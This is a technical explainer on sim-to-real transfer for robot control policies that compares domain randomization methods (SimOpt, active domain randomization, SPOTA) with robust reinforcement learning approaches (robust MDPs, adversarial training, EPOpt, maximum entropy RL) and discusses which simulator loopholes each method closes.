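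A network can store information without using it, so Akkaya and colleagues also interfered with the policy during simulated trials. Normally the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip took longer, and the time then fell again. This slowdown was smaller than the one at the start of a trial, which suggests that part of the initial delay came from the cube's awkward starting position. When they changed the physical parameters without erasing the memory, the policy was more likely to drop the cube, probably because it was still acting on outdated information. After they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never returned to normal.

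The real hand seemed to drop the cube more often early in a trial and after it had trouble with one face for a while, which fits these results, though the team did not measure it. Akkaya and colleagues suggested that after several seconds with a nearly motionless cube, the memory lacked the information needed for flips.

Only the first approach resembles Jakobi's base-set-exclusive controllers, which ignored the implementation aspects. A policy with memory may measure a randomized property and act on the result. This is desirable for mass or friction, which exist in reality and affect which action is right. Jakobi also allowed controllers to rely on the base set.

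A policy's ability to identify which simulator it is in becomes a drawback when the simulator has an error. Jakobi's remedy, making false features unreliable, works only if a controller cannot tell in which trials a feature is reliable. Suppose a physics engine miscalculates contacts at low friction, so that a hand can flip a cube with a touch too light to work in reality. A policy without memory would lose reward by trying this in every simulator, but one with memory could test the friction first, use the light touch where it works, and flip the cube properly elsewhere. It would score well across all of p(ξ), but a real hand with slippery fingers would drop the cube.

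## How wide to randomize, and what width costs

The designer of a randomized simulator has to choose the distribution p(ξ) before training starts. If its ranges are too narrow, the real robot's parameters may lie outside them. Wider ranges are more likely to include those parameters, but they make the task harder to learn and may force the policy to compromise between different settings. They can also include settings that make the task impossible.

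In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. They varied the sizes of the peg and the box with the hole, as well as the properties of the rope, over wide ranges. In many of the resulting simulators, the task was impossible because the peg was too large for the hole or the rope was too short. Such episodes take up training time and improve the policy very little.

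### The cabinet drawer

Chebotar and colleagues studied the effect of width in a simpler simulated task, in which an arm had to pull open a cabinet drawer by its handle. Only the cabinet's sideways position varied, following a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer within 200 rounds of training. As the standard deviation rose to 10 cm, the policies became conservative, reaching the handle but not opening the drawer. Most of the reward came from reaching the handle, so a policy that stopped there still scored fairly well. When the position varied in all three directions, any standard deviation above 2 cm kept the arm from learning even to reach the handle.

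The policy received the handle's position as an input, so it didn't need one movement that worked for every cabinet. A policy that opens the drawer at most of these positions may well exist, but training did not find it. The network had only two layers of 64 units, and a larger network or more training might have handled more variation. Carvalho and Nolfi's simulated humanoid similarly learned to walk only when its starting posture varied little.

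### Moving the distribution with real trials

Chebotar and colleagues started with a narrow distribution and moved it, rather than widening it until it included the real robot. Their method, SimOpt, repeats four steps.

1. The program trains a policy on simulators drawn from the current p(ξ).
2. The real robot runs this policy a few times while sensors record its joint angles and the position of the peg or handle.
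3. The program runs the same policy in thousands of simulators drawn from p(ξ) and measures how much each simulated recording differs from the real ones.
4. It shifts p(ξ) toward the simulators with the smallest differences.

A limit on the size of each shift keeps p(ξ) close to the simulators in which the policy has trained.

The researchers first tested this with a second simulated cabinet in place of a real one, positioned 15 cm from where the initial distribution placed it. Ordinary randomization would have needed a standard deviation of at least 10 cm to cover that distance, and training had failed at that width. SimOpt needed three rounds for the 15 cm distance and five for a distance of 22 cm.

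On real robots, each round used only three trials. After two rounds, the arm swung the peg into the hole in 18 of 20 test trials. In the drawer task, the first policy pushed too hard against the handle with one finger, which forced the gripper open. After one round, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 test trials.

SimOpt matches recorded behavior but may not find the correct physical values. For instance, extra damping can offset too much give in a joint. A policy trained on such a distribution may work for the recorded movement but fail at another where the two errors no longer cancel. Like OpenAI's manually adjusted ranges, the distribution may also suit the one robot used for the trials better than others.

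### Choosing simulators by the policy's performance

A program can also adjust the distribution without any real trials, by checking how the policy performs in simulation. Akkaya and colleagues widened ranges automatically in this way for the Rubik's cube. If friction currently ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 times its calibrated value and the policy performs well at 1.1, the program might raise the upper limit to 1.15. Unlike the policy in the drawer experiment, this one never has to learn a wide range from scratch.

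However, the width then depends on what the policy can handle, not on how uncertain the designer is about the real robot. The range of a parameter that hardly affects the task can grow quickly, while the range of one that matters a great deal may stay narrow and could still exclude the real value when training ends.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, kept the ranges fixed and changed how often the program drew each value. Their motivating example was a simulated spacecraft that had to land softly. The strength of its main engine varied from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines made landing harder, and below 7.5 it was impossible. An agent trained uniformly on the full range did badly with weak engines. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the full range.

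In that example, the researchers knew which simulators were hard, whereas active domain randomization searches for hard ones automatically. The agent runs in the default simulator and in varied ones, and a network called a discriminator estimates which type produced each recording. A group of sampling policies proposes parameter values for the varied simulators and earns reward when the discriminator correctly identifies their recordings. The agent trains only in the varied simulators. Once it behaves there much as it does in the default one, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the recordings, so the sampling policies earn more reward by proposing other values.

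In the landing task, the proposals were nearly uniform for the first 650,000 steps. They then concentrated on strong engines, which the agent was handling badly, and moved to weak engines once it had learned to land with strong ones. The final agent performed almost as well as the one trained on the hand-picked range.

The advantage of active sampling over uniform sampling should grow with the number of parameters. If a task is hard only when eight parameters all lie in the lowest quarter of their ranges, uniform sampling produces a hard case on average once in 65,536 draws. Mehta and colleagues trained a simulated arm while varying eight parameters, the strength and gain settings of its four joints, then tested it with weaker joints than any in training. Active sampling gave better and more consistent results than uniform sampling. In a puck-pushing task with two varied parameters, it did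 better in all but one of the test regions.

The discriminator detects differences in behavior, which are only a proxy for difficulty. An agent would presumably always behave differently in an impossible simulator than in the default one, so the sampling policies could keep proposing impossible simulators. The designer still has to exclude these, as Mehta and colleagues did by starting the engine's range at 8.

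### Why the winning score is too high

Even with a well-chosen p(ξ), a program can score a policy in only a finite number of simulators. Suppose it draws n of them, ξ₁ to ξₙ, and uses the same ones throughout training. A policy with parameters θ then has the average score

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [ J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ) ]

Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over the whole distribution. If the policy is fixed before the draw, its average score on the sample is unbiased, meaning E[ Ĵₙ(θ) ] = J(θ), where E averages over possible draws. But the optimizer picks its policy after the draw, choosing the one that scores highest on that sample.

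Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. To see why it arises, take any fixed policy θ. The highest score on the sample is at least as high as the score of θ:

max over θ′ of Ĵₙ(θ′) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ)

Averaging both sides over possible draws gives

E[ max over θ′ of Ĵₙ(θ′) ] ≥ J(θ)

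This holds for every θ, including the one with the highest true average, so

E[ max over θ′ of Ĵₙ(θ′) ] ≥ max over θ of J(θ)

The bias is the winner's expected score on the sample minus the best true average that any policy can reach, and it is never negative. The winner's own true average may be lower than that best average.

The same reasoning applies to circuits and chips. Suppose half of all chips are fast and half are slow. Circuit A scores 1 on fast chips and 0 on slow ones, and circuit B does the reverse, so both have a true average of 0.5. An engineer who tests both circuits on the same randomly chosen chips and keeps the better one will see the following average score.

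| Test chips | Average score of the winner on the test chips | Its average on all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The bias never grows as the sample gets larger. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of its average scores on n + 1 smaller samples, each of which leaves out a different simulator. On each smaller sample, the policy can score no higher than the best policy for that sample. The expected winning score with n + 1 simulators is therefore no higher than with n.

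Comparing more designs has the opposite effect. If an engineer tests 100 circuits on five chips, and each circuit works on a random half of all chips independently of the others, the best-scoring circuit will work on about 99% of the test chips on average, but only 50% of all chips.

Thompson used only five chips in 1998, and Thompson and Layzell used only four in 2000, so their final circuits' scores probably overestimate performance on other chips. Ranking circuits by their lowest score, as Thompson and Layzell did, does not remove this bias. On average, the winner's lowest score on the four test chips is at least as high as any circuit's average lowest score on four new chips. In a production run of thousands, the lowest score would probably fall further, because adding chips can lower the minimum but not raise it.

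Chips not used in the search would give an unbiased estimate, as long as nobody used the results to choose among circuits. Miller and Hartmann similarly retested their simulated circuits with 50 new sets of random values.

Programs that keep drawing new simulators have much less of this bias. Peng and colleagues' robot arm, for example, trained on about a million episodes, each with a new draw. A small bias makes the score accurate for p(ξ), but p(ξ) may still differ from reality.

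### A stopping rule

The bias depends on the best policy over infinitely many simulators, so a program cannot compute it directly. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap. For a trained policy, which they call the candidate, it is

G = max over θ of J(θ) − J(candidate)

Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses an estimate of G to decide when to stop training.

1. The program draws a set of simulators and trains the candidate on them.
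2. It draws several new sets and trains a separate reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators on which that reference policy trained, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and records the differences in score.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the average difference. If the limit is no higher than a threshold chosen in advance, training stops. Otherwise the program draws larger sets and repeats the process.

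Each reference policy has an advantage, because it trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If it is the best possible policy for them, this advantage makes the estimated gap too large by exactly the bias, on average:

E[ estimated gap ] = G + bias

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a small expected gap means that both are small.

Reinforcement learning often finds a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Some reference policies did worse than the candidate in their own simulators. When this happens, SPOTA substitutes a better reference policy if it has one, and otherwise counts the difference as zero. But all the reference policies start from the candidate, so they may get stuck where it did. The estimated gap would then be small even if a much better policy existed.

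The check also requires many extra simulators. With ten reference sets, each as large as the candidate's set, only one eleventh of the simulators would train the policy the robot eventually uses.

Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real machines, a tilting plate that centers a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with randomization, including those from a comparison method without SPOTA's stopping rule, usually worked on both machines. The experiment therefore supports randomization more clearly than it supports the stopping rule.

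### What theory guarantees

Muratore and colleagues assume that the target comes from the same distribution as the training simulators. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, make a similar assumption and ask how much reward a policy loses because the simulator that matches reality is not known in advance. They define this loss as the highest reward any policy could earn in the real world minus the reward the randomized policy earns there.

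The simplest setting has M simulators, each equally likely in training, and one of them matches the real world exactly. The policy has memory, and training finds the policy with the best average score. With suitable actions, the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. An episode lasts H steps, and the loss cannot exceed H.

Chen and colleagues prove that in long episodes the loss is much smaller than H. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in the effect of at least one action in one state, the loss is at most of order log³H. Without that condition, it is at most of order √H, apart from logarithmic factors. A similar √H bound holds for infinitely many simulators if they vary smoothly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the √H bound for an episode of 10,000 steps is 100, or 1 percent of the maximum loss. The proof relies on being able to identify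 the simulator early in the episode and act well from then on.

The bound also grows with the number of simulators, M. Suppose some policy loses at most g in every simulator. The randomized policy has the best average, so its average loss is also at most g. However, its entire loss could fall on the one simulator that matches reality, where it could be as large as M × g.

This argument adds one factor of M to the bound. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) tightened Chen and colleagues' analysis for clearly different simulators to get a bound of order M³ log(MH). Doubling M, the number of simulators, multiplies this bound by roughly eight, although the actual loss may grow more slowly.

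Many robots do not meet the assumptions. If a robot can make a mistake it cannot undo, the loss can be proportional to H. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, could drop its block, and its screw hole meant that no simulator matched it exactly.

### What a fixed set of real data adds

SimOpt needs new trials on the real robot after each round of training. Offline domain randomization uses only existing recordings, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The program fits a normal distribution over the simulator parameters, with mean μ and covariance Σ, by maximizing

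the sum over all recordings of log E[ P(next state | state, action, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from N(μ, Σ)

The method looks for the distribution that makes the recorded transitions most probable, then trains a policy on simulators drawn from that distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the number of recordings grows, μ converges to the robot's true parameters and Σ converges to zero. With unlimited data, the method therefore stops randomizing and becomes system identification, the estimation of physical parameters from measurements.

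The proof assumes that one of the simulators matches the robot and that the recordings contain enough information to identify it. For example, if the robot never touches the table, the recordings contain no information about the table's friction. In such cases the estimate approaches a set of distributions that all fit the data equally well, and the designer needs other information to choose among them.

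If no simulator matches the robot, Fickinger and colleagues show that

loss in reality ≤ loss in the fitted model + 4H²Δ

where Δ is the largest error in the fitted model's probabilities for the next state, over all states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the loss in a 100-step episode cannot exceed 100 anyway. The bound improves on this only if Δ is below 0.25 percent, a demanding standard for a simulator of colliding objects.

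### Measuring or randomizing

In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared the value of measurement and randomization experimentally on a pendulum control task. A second simulator stood in for the real pendulum. Its hidden parameters were a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, and the initial guess for each was 1.0.

They estimated the hidden pendulum's mass and length from 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 trials with random torques. They then trained a policy either at the estimated values or across a range around them, up to 50 percent in each direction. Five trial counts, five widths and ten repetitions of each combination made 250 training runs. The score was a negative cost, so values closer to zero are better.

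| Trials for measurement | Simulators used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | full plausible range | −749 |
| 5 | estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | estimate only | −337 |
| 50 | estimate ± 50 percent | about −516 |

Ten trials brought nearly all of the improvement. Randomizing over the full plausible range, which included the true pendulum, did not score significantly better than using the initial guess. Once any measurements were available, randomizing around the estimate lowered the score, and even randomizing by 20 percent in each direction did slightly but significantly worse than not randomizing. The overall pattern was the same in tests with other pendulums and noise levels. But without measurements, randomization helped when the initial guess was especially far off.

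Randomization used no trials on the hidden pendulum, so it did not really compete with measurement for one budget. The experiment tested whether randomization could replace measurement and whether it still helped after measurement. The conditions favored measurement, since both simulators used the same equations and differed only in two numbers. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this, and they note that policies trained on wide ranges may have needed more than the 75,000 training steps each policy received. They do not mention giving the policies memory. Without it, the widely trained policies could not have identified the pendulum, which Chen and colleagues' analysis requires.

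Rizvi and Tomar recommend that engineers measure the parameters they can and randomize the rest. They cite two studies that appear to favor other approaches. In one, adapting the simulator to the task worked better than matching the robot's physics exactly. In the other, adding random forces during training did about as well as adapting the policy on the robot. In both studies, no parameter values could make the simulator reproduce the real system, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful in such cases.

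## Robust reinforcement learning: training for the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning optimizes a policy's worst-case performance over a specified set of environments, called the uncertainty set, whereas domain randomization optimizes average performance across simulators. Some practical versions are less strict and use the worst few environments instead of the single worst.

### Ten conditions

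Suppose an engineer tests two policies under ten equally likely conditions. One does the task as intended and scores 0.80 in all ten. The other uses a shortcut and scores 1.00 in nine and 0 in the tenth, where the detail it relies on is missing.

| Ranking by | Honest policy | Shortcut | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 0.80 | 0.90 | shortcut |
| Mean of the worst two | 0.80 | 0.50 | honest policy |
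| Worst condition | 0.80 | 0 | honest policy |

*An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) points out that an average can stay close to its maximum even when scores drop sharply in some conditions. If the shortcut fails in a fraction f of conditions, its mean score is 1 − f. With these scores, averaging therefore rejects the shortcut only if it fails in more than 20 percent of conditions.

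Now suppose the engineer averages only over the worst fraction ε of conditions. If f is smaller than ε, the shortcut's score is 1 − f/ε, which drops below 0.80 once f exceeds 0.2ε. This threshold is 4 percent for the worst fifth of conditions and 2 percent for the worst tenth. Ranking by the worst condition, as Thompson and Layzell did with their four chips, rejects a shortcut that fails anywhere in the set.

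A shortcut that scores 1.00 in all ten conditions passes all of these tests, because stricter rankings give more weight to low-scoring conditions and the shortcut has none.

### The robust decision problem

The theory comes from operations research, where the standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, the decision maker takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the system moves to the next state s′ with some probability. In practice, people estimate these probabilities from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the estimates are often far from accurate and that the best policy can be very sensitive to them.

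Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, therefore replaced the single estimate for each state and action with a set P(s, a) of possible probability distributions. Together these sets make up the uncertainty set U, and the task is to find

max over policies of min over dynamics in U of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

One can picture this as a game in which the decision maker announces a policy and an adversary who has seen it chooses the dynamics under which it performs worst. The adversary represents what the engineer doesn't know about the dynamics, so the model applies even when there is no real opponent.

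Without uncertainty, a program can solve such problems with the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the best expected reward from there on. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. The program starts with any guess for V, computes the right side for every state, uses the results as its next guess, and repeats. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that this works because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the error falls to a tenth of its initial size within 22 rounds.

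Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that the extra minimum adds practically no computing time for certain sets of distributions. These sets limit how far each distribution can lie from the estimate, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure.

### Why the worst case has to separate by state

In the robust Bellman equation, the adversary chooses a distribution for each state and action separately. This gives the true worst case only if the choice for one state and action does not restrict the choices for others. Iyengar calls this property rectangularity.

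The robust Bellman equation can undervalue a route when the uncertain conditions along it depend on each other. Suppose a robot has to cross two rooms, and the engineer knows that exactly one of them is wet. The robot gets through a dry room with probability 0.9 and a wet one with probability 0.5, so it gets through both with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whichever is wet. A program that uses the robust Bellman equation works backward from the second room and assumes the worst case in each, so it treats both rooms as wet and computes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the robot could instead take a detour that succeeds with probability 0.35, the program would choose the detour, although the direct route is better whichever room is wet.

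Iyengar states that the equation gives the correct value if and only if the uncertainty set is rectangular. Later work found some exceptions, but *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the existing exceptions also require that the reward not depend on the next state. For sets with no special structure, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy may be strongly NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large problems. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the robust problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets, and without rectangularity, each round of the calculation is not guaranteed to shrink the error.

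The best policy may also need memory. In the example, a robot that has found the first room dry knows that the second is wet, and could slow down there.

Most simulator parameters violate rectangularity. A puck has one mass for the whole episode, so if it is heavy in one state it is heavy in all of them. An engineer could enlarge the uncertainty set to make it rectangular, but training would then prepare the policy for a puck that is heavy in some states and light in others, depending on which makes the task harder.

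Rectangular sets also differ in how much the adversary knows. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that sets with a separate choice for every state and action in effect let the adversary see the action first. A weaker version separates the choices only by state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example of the difference. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, while the other action leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. If p can be anything from 0 to 1 and the adversary sees the action first, the robot always ends up in the bad state. If the adversary has to fix p first, a robot that chooses its action by flipping a coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is.

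Random actions can therefore protect against an unknown environment, but they can be hard to justify in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of a doctor, who would find it hard to explain why a random number decided the treatment.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

A walking robot has a continuous range of joint angles and speeds, so no program can list its states and solve the equation for each. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues instead trained a second neural network as an adversary. It applies forces to the simulated robot at chosen points, and its reward at every step is the negative of the robot's reward. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the extra friction resembles a force at the feet against the direction of motion.

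Training improves the robot's policy for some number of updates against a fixed adversary, then improves the adversary against the fixed policy, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the policy could adapt to its particular pushes.

Pinto and colleagues tried this on five simulated tasks, with 50 training runs for each. When a cart was balancing a pole, the adversary learned to push the pole further over once it had begun to tilt. It learned to push a one-legged hopper sideways while the foot was in the air, and to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground.

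Every policy trained at one standard mass and friction and was then tested at other values. Policies trained against the adversary kept more of their reward than ordinary ones for most combinations of mass and friction. They also did better on average in the four harder tasks when there was no disturbance. The advantage is less consistent when only the best policy from each method is compared. The best adversarially trained policy scored higher on a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418) and a running robot (5,444 against 5,093), tied on the pole, and scored slightly lower on the hopper and a swimmer.

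The designer must choose how hard the adversary may push. At zero strength the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at very high strength the robot can never succeed and learns nothing. Training can also go wrong at intermediate strengths. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the robot and push too hard, which makes training unstable. Some researchers have tried to prevent this with stability conditions from control theory, which require extra tuning and computation. Others allow the adversary to alter only the robot's actions. This limits the damage but prepares the robot less well for lasting changes in the dynamics.

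Other experiments gave mixed results. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained policies to drive a simulated car, then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. Under attack, policies from Pinto and colleagues' method earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. A version of the method in which the adversary's reward was not the exact negative of the driver's had no failures. Akkaya and colleagues' trained adversary had prepared policies less well than random networks did.

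A single adversary may also find only one way to make the robot fail. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) describes training against a group of adversaries and updating only the few that currently do the most damage. To the researchers' surprise, when they updated the whole group instead, the policy did badly even against the worst adversary from its own training.

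### The worst tenth of the simulators

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) keeps domain randomization's random draws but changes which episodes the policy learns from. It maximizes the average score over the worst fraction ε of simulators, a quantity known in finance as the conditional value at risk. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The program draws 240 simulators from p(ξ).
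2. The current policy runs for one episode in each.
3. The program ranks the episodes by total reward and discards all but the worst fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, it keeps 24.
4. It adjusts the policy to increase the reward in the episodes that remain.

Discarding the good episodes from the start made learning unstable, because a policy that has not yet learned the task needs successful episodes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all episodes for the first 100 rounds and switched to the chosen ε for the last 100.

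Their main test used a simulated one-legged hopper and varied four parameters: torso mass, ground friction, joint damping, and joint inertia. They tested the policies on a grid of parameter values. A total reward above about 2,500 roughly means that the hopper kept moving for the whole episode without falling.

| Episodes used in training | Mean | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
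| Worst 5 percent | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |
| Worst 10 percent | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Worst 20 percent | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| Worst 50 percent | 3,122 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| All, from one average simulator | 1,710 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |

Ordinary domain randomization (the row for all episodes) gave the highest mean, but its hopper apparently fell in more than a quarter of the tests. Training on the worst tenth of episodes lowered the mean by 5 percent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst twentieth lowered the mean by a further 6 percent and also lowered the 10th percentile. The policy trained on the worst half did slightly worse at the 10th percentile than the one trained on all episodes, so some of the differences are probably due to chance in training.

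Training on many simulators instead of one affected mean performance more than the choice of ε did. Policies trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 units fell over when the mass was even slightly different.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the torso mass fixed at 6 while the other three parameters varied. In testing, it handled a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied during training. Training for bad friction and damping evidently helped with bad masses too, so engineers can hope for some protection against effects that nobody thought to vary. However, mass was still an ordinary parameter of the same simulator, and they did not use a real robot.

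EPOpt runs only one episode in each simulator, so the worst tenth includes episodes that went badly because of an unlucky start as well as episodes in difficult simulators. EPOpt can also miss rare failures. In the ten-condition example, a shortcut that fails in 1 percent of conditions would score 0.90 over the worst tenth, still higher than the honest policy.

### Random actions as protection

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning uses neither an adversary nor a set of simulators. It adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the reward:

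E[ sum over steps of ( r + α × H ) ]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice in the current state. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. Many researchers already trained policies this way and suspected that it made the policies robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that it makes them robust to certain disturbances.

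Their first theorem shows that the objective above, with α = 1, equals the worst-case reward over a set of reward functions that are not too much lower than the original. The adversary sees the policy and reduces the reward most for the actions that the policy chooses most often, so a policy that spreads its choices loses less.

One of their examples has a single decision between two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. Suppose the adversary may replace these with any rewards x and y for which

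exp(2 − x) + exp(1 − y) ≤ 2

The original rewards just satisfy this limit. An ordinary policy always takes the first action and earns 2, but the adversary can cut that to 1.31 by making the reward for the second action extremely high, since the policy never collects it. The maximum entropy policy takes the first action 73 percent of the time. It earns 1.73 with the original rewards, 0.27 less than the ordinary policy. However, the adversary cannot push it below 1.62, which is 0.31 more than the ordinary policy earns in its worst case.

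The theorem about changed dynamics has more conditions. The engineer must train on a pessimistic version of the reward, which combines the logarithm of the reward with a term for how unpredictable the next state is. Training then maximizes a lower bound on the original reward under the worst dynamics in a certain set. That set is larger when the policy's actions are more random, so raising α gives more protection. Computing the pessimistic reward requires knowing the dynamics, except in special cases such as noise of constant strength. The set also differs from those in earlier robust methods, and Eysenbach and Levine caution that the guarantee may not extend to them.

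In one simulated test of the idea, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the displacement of the hole that made each policy perform worst. Both the ordinary and the maximum entropy policy almost always succeeded when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum entropy policy solved the task, and beyond that neither did. The ordinary policy always approached the hole by the same route, while the maximum entropy policy had learned many routes.

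Adding random noise to an ordinary policy's actions did not have the same effect. In a navigation task, the noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also drove it into heavily penalized areas. The maximum entropy policy acted almost predictably near those areas and more randomly elsewhere. When the researchers changed the masses of simulated robots, the maximum entropy policy with a large α did at least as well as two methods that train an adversary. In another test, they moved a puck mid-episode, and only the policy with the largest α withstood the larger shifts.

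### Caution, and the choice of the set

Worst-case training can also reject a good policy. Suppose a third policy in the ten-condition example scores 0.95 in nine conditions and 0.75 in the tenth, perhaps because it moves fast and sometimes slips on a wet floor. It uses no loophole, and its mean of 0.93 is the highest of the three. But if policies are ranked by their single worst condition, the honest policy comes first, at 0.80. If they are ranked by the average of their worst two, the fast policy comes first, at 0.85, and the shortcut is still rejected. This is a reason to use a worst fraction, as EPOpt does, rather than the single worst case.

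The outcome also depends heavily on which environments the designer includes. If the task is impossible in one of the ten conditions, every policy scores 0 there, and the worst case no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Impossible simulators only waste some episodes under domain randomization, but they do more harm under EPOpt. If a tenth of the simulators are impossible and ε = 0.1, they could supply nearly all the episodes the policy learns from. Muratore and colleagues warn that physically implausible parameters can make a simulation numerically unstable, and a method that seeks out low scores is likely to concentrate on such cases.

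With enough data, the designer can estimate the set of possible parameters instead of guessing it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) derives the set from past observations, as a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. With that same probability, the policy will do at least as well as its worst score over the region. More observations generally shrink the region, so the policy can be less cautious.

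Such a guarantee covers errors in the model's numbers but not effects missing from the model. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists many effects that robot simulators usually omit, including links that bend under load, parts that wear out, and batteries. A battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of power, so a real robot may lack the force for a quick movement that always works in simulation. Varying masses and friction values does not reproduce this voltage drop. A trained adversary could imitate its effect only by pushing where the motors would have fallen short, but the adversary for Pinto and colleagues' hopper could push only on its foot.

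## Which loopholes each method closes and which it leaves open

A method can remove a loophole only if its tests vary the detail the loophole depends on. An exploit that works under every tested condition survives even if candidates are ranked by their worst result, and adding more conditions in which it works doesn't remove it.

The table compares the five methods on this basis. "Noise" means disturbances that change at every step of a trial. E marks entries based at least partly on experiments, and R marks those based on reasoning alone. "Absent" means that the search never encounters the detail and so can't come to depend on it.

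| Source of the loophole | Several chips | Noise | Minimal simulation | Domain randomization | Robust reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of one device | mostly closed (E) | open (R) | mostly absent (R) | partly closed (E) | partly closed (R) |
| Narrow range of temperatures or parameters | closed within the tested range (E) | partly closed (E) | closed (E) | closed (E) | closed (E) |
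| Signal present in the laboratory | open (R) | absent (R) | absent (R) | absent (R) | absent (R) |
| Simulator error in a randomized parameter | absent (R) | partly closed (E) | closed (E) | closed (E) | closed (E) |
| Structural error in every simulated variant | absent (R) | open (R) | closed if the designer spots it (E) | open (E) | open (R) |
| Regularity of the randomization itself | open (R) | open (E) | mostly closed (R) | partly open (R) | partly open (R) |
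| Flaw in the score or its measurement | open (R) | mostly open (E) | open (R) | open (E) | open (R) |

### Devices, parameters and stray signals

Testing on several real chips protects most directly against the quirks of one device, but there is little evidence that it works. Thompson's experiments produced some robustness, but the accounts of them include no results for chips that were not used in the search.

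A simulator contains no individual chip or robot, but calibrating it against one can introduce that individual's characteristics. OpenAI's 2018 policy, for example, did much worse after the team modified the robot hand they had used to tune the simulator's ranges. Noise does not prevent this dependence on one individual, because the noise averages out.

For policies trained in simulation, training over a range that includes the real value fixes both a narrow parameter range and a wrong parameter value. Peng and colleagues' puck experiment is good evidence for this on a real robot, while the evidence for robust reinforcement learning comes from tests in simulators. Noise discourages designs that need exact values, but it does not prepare designs for a lasting shift in those values.

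Testing on ten chips in one room would not have exposed the evolved radio, since all ten would have received signals from the same computers. An engineer could put some chips in another building, but only after thinking to vary the surroundings. Simulated circuits cannot pick up radio signals unless a programmer adds those signals to the simulation.

### A few real chips or thousands of simulated ones

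Two chips of the same model differ in every property that varied during manufacture, including properties nobody has named. An engineer who tests on both varies all of these properties without listing them, but can afford only a few chips. A program can simulate thousands of chips, but they differ only in the parameters the programmer chose to vary.

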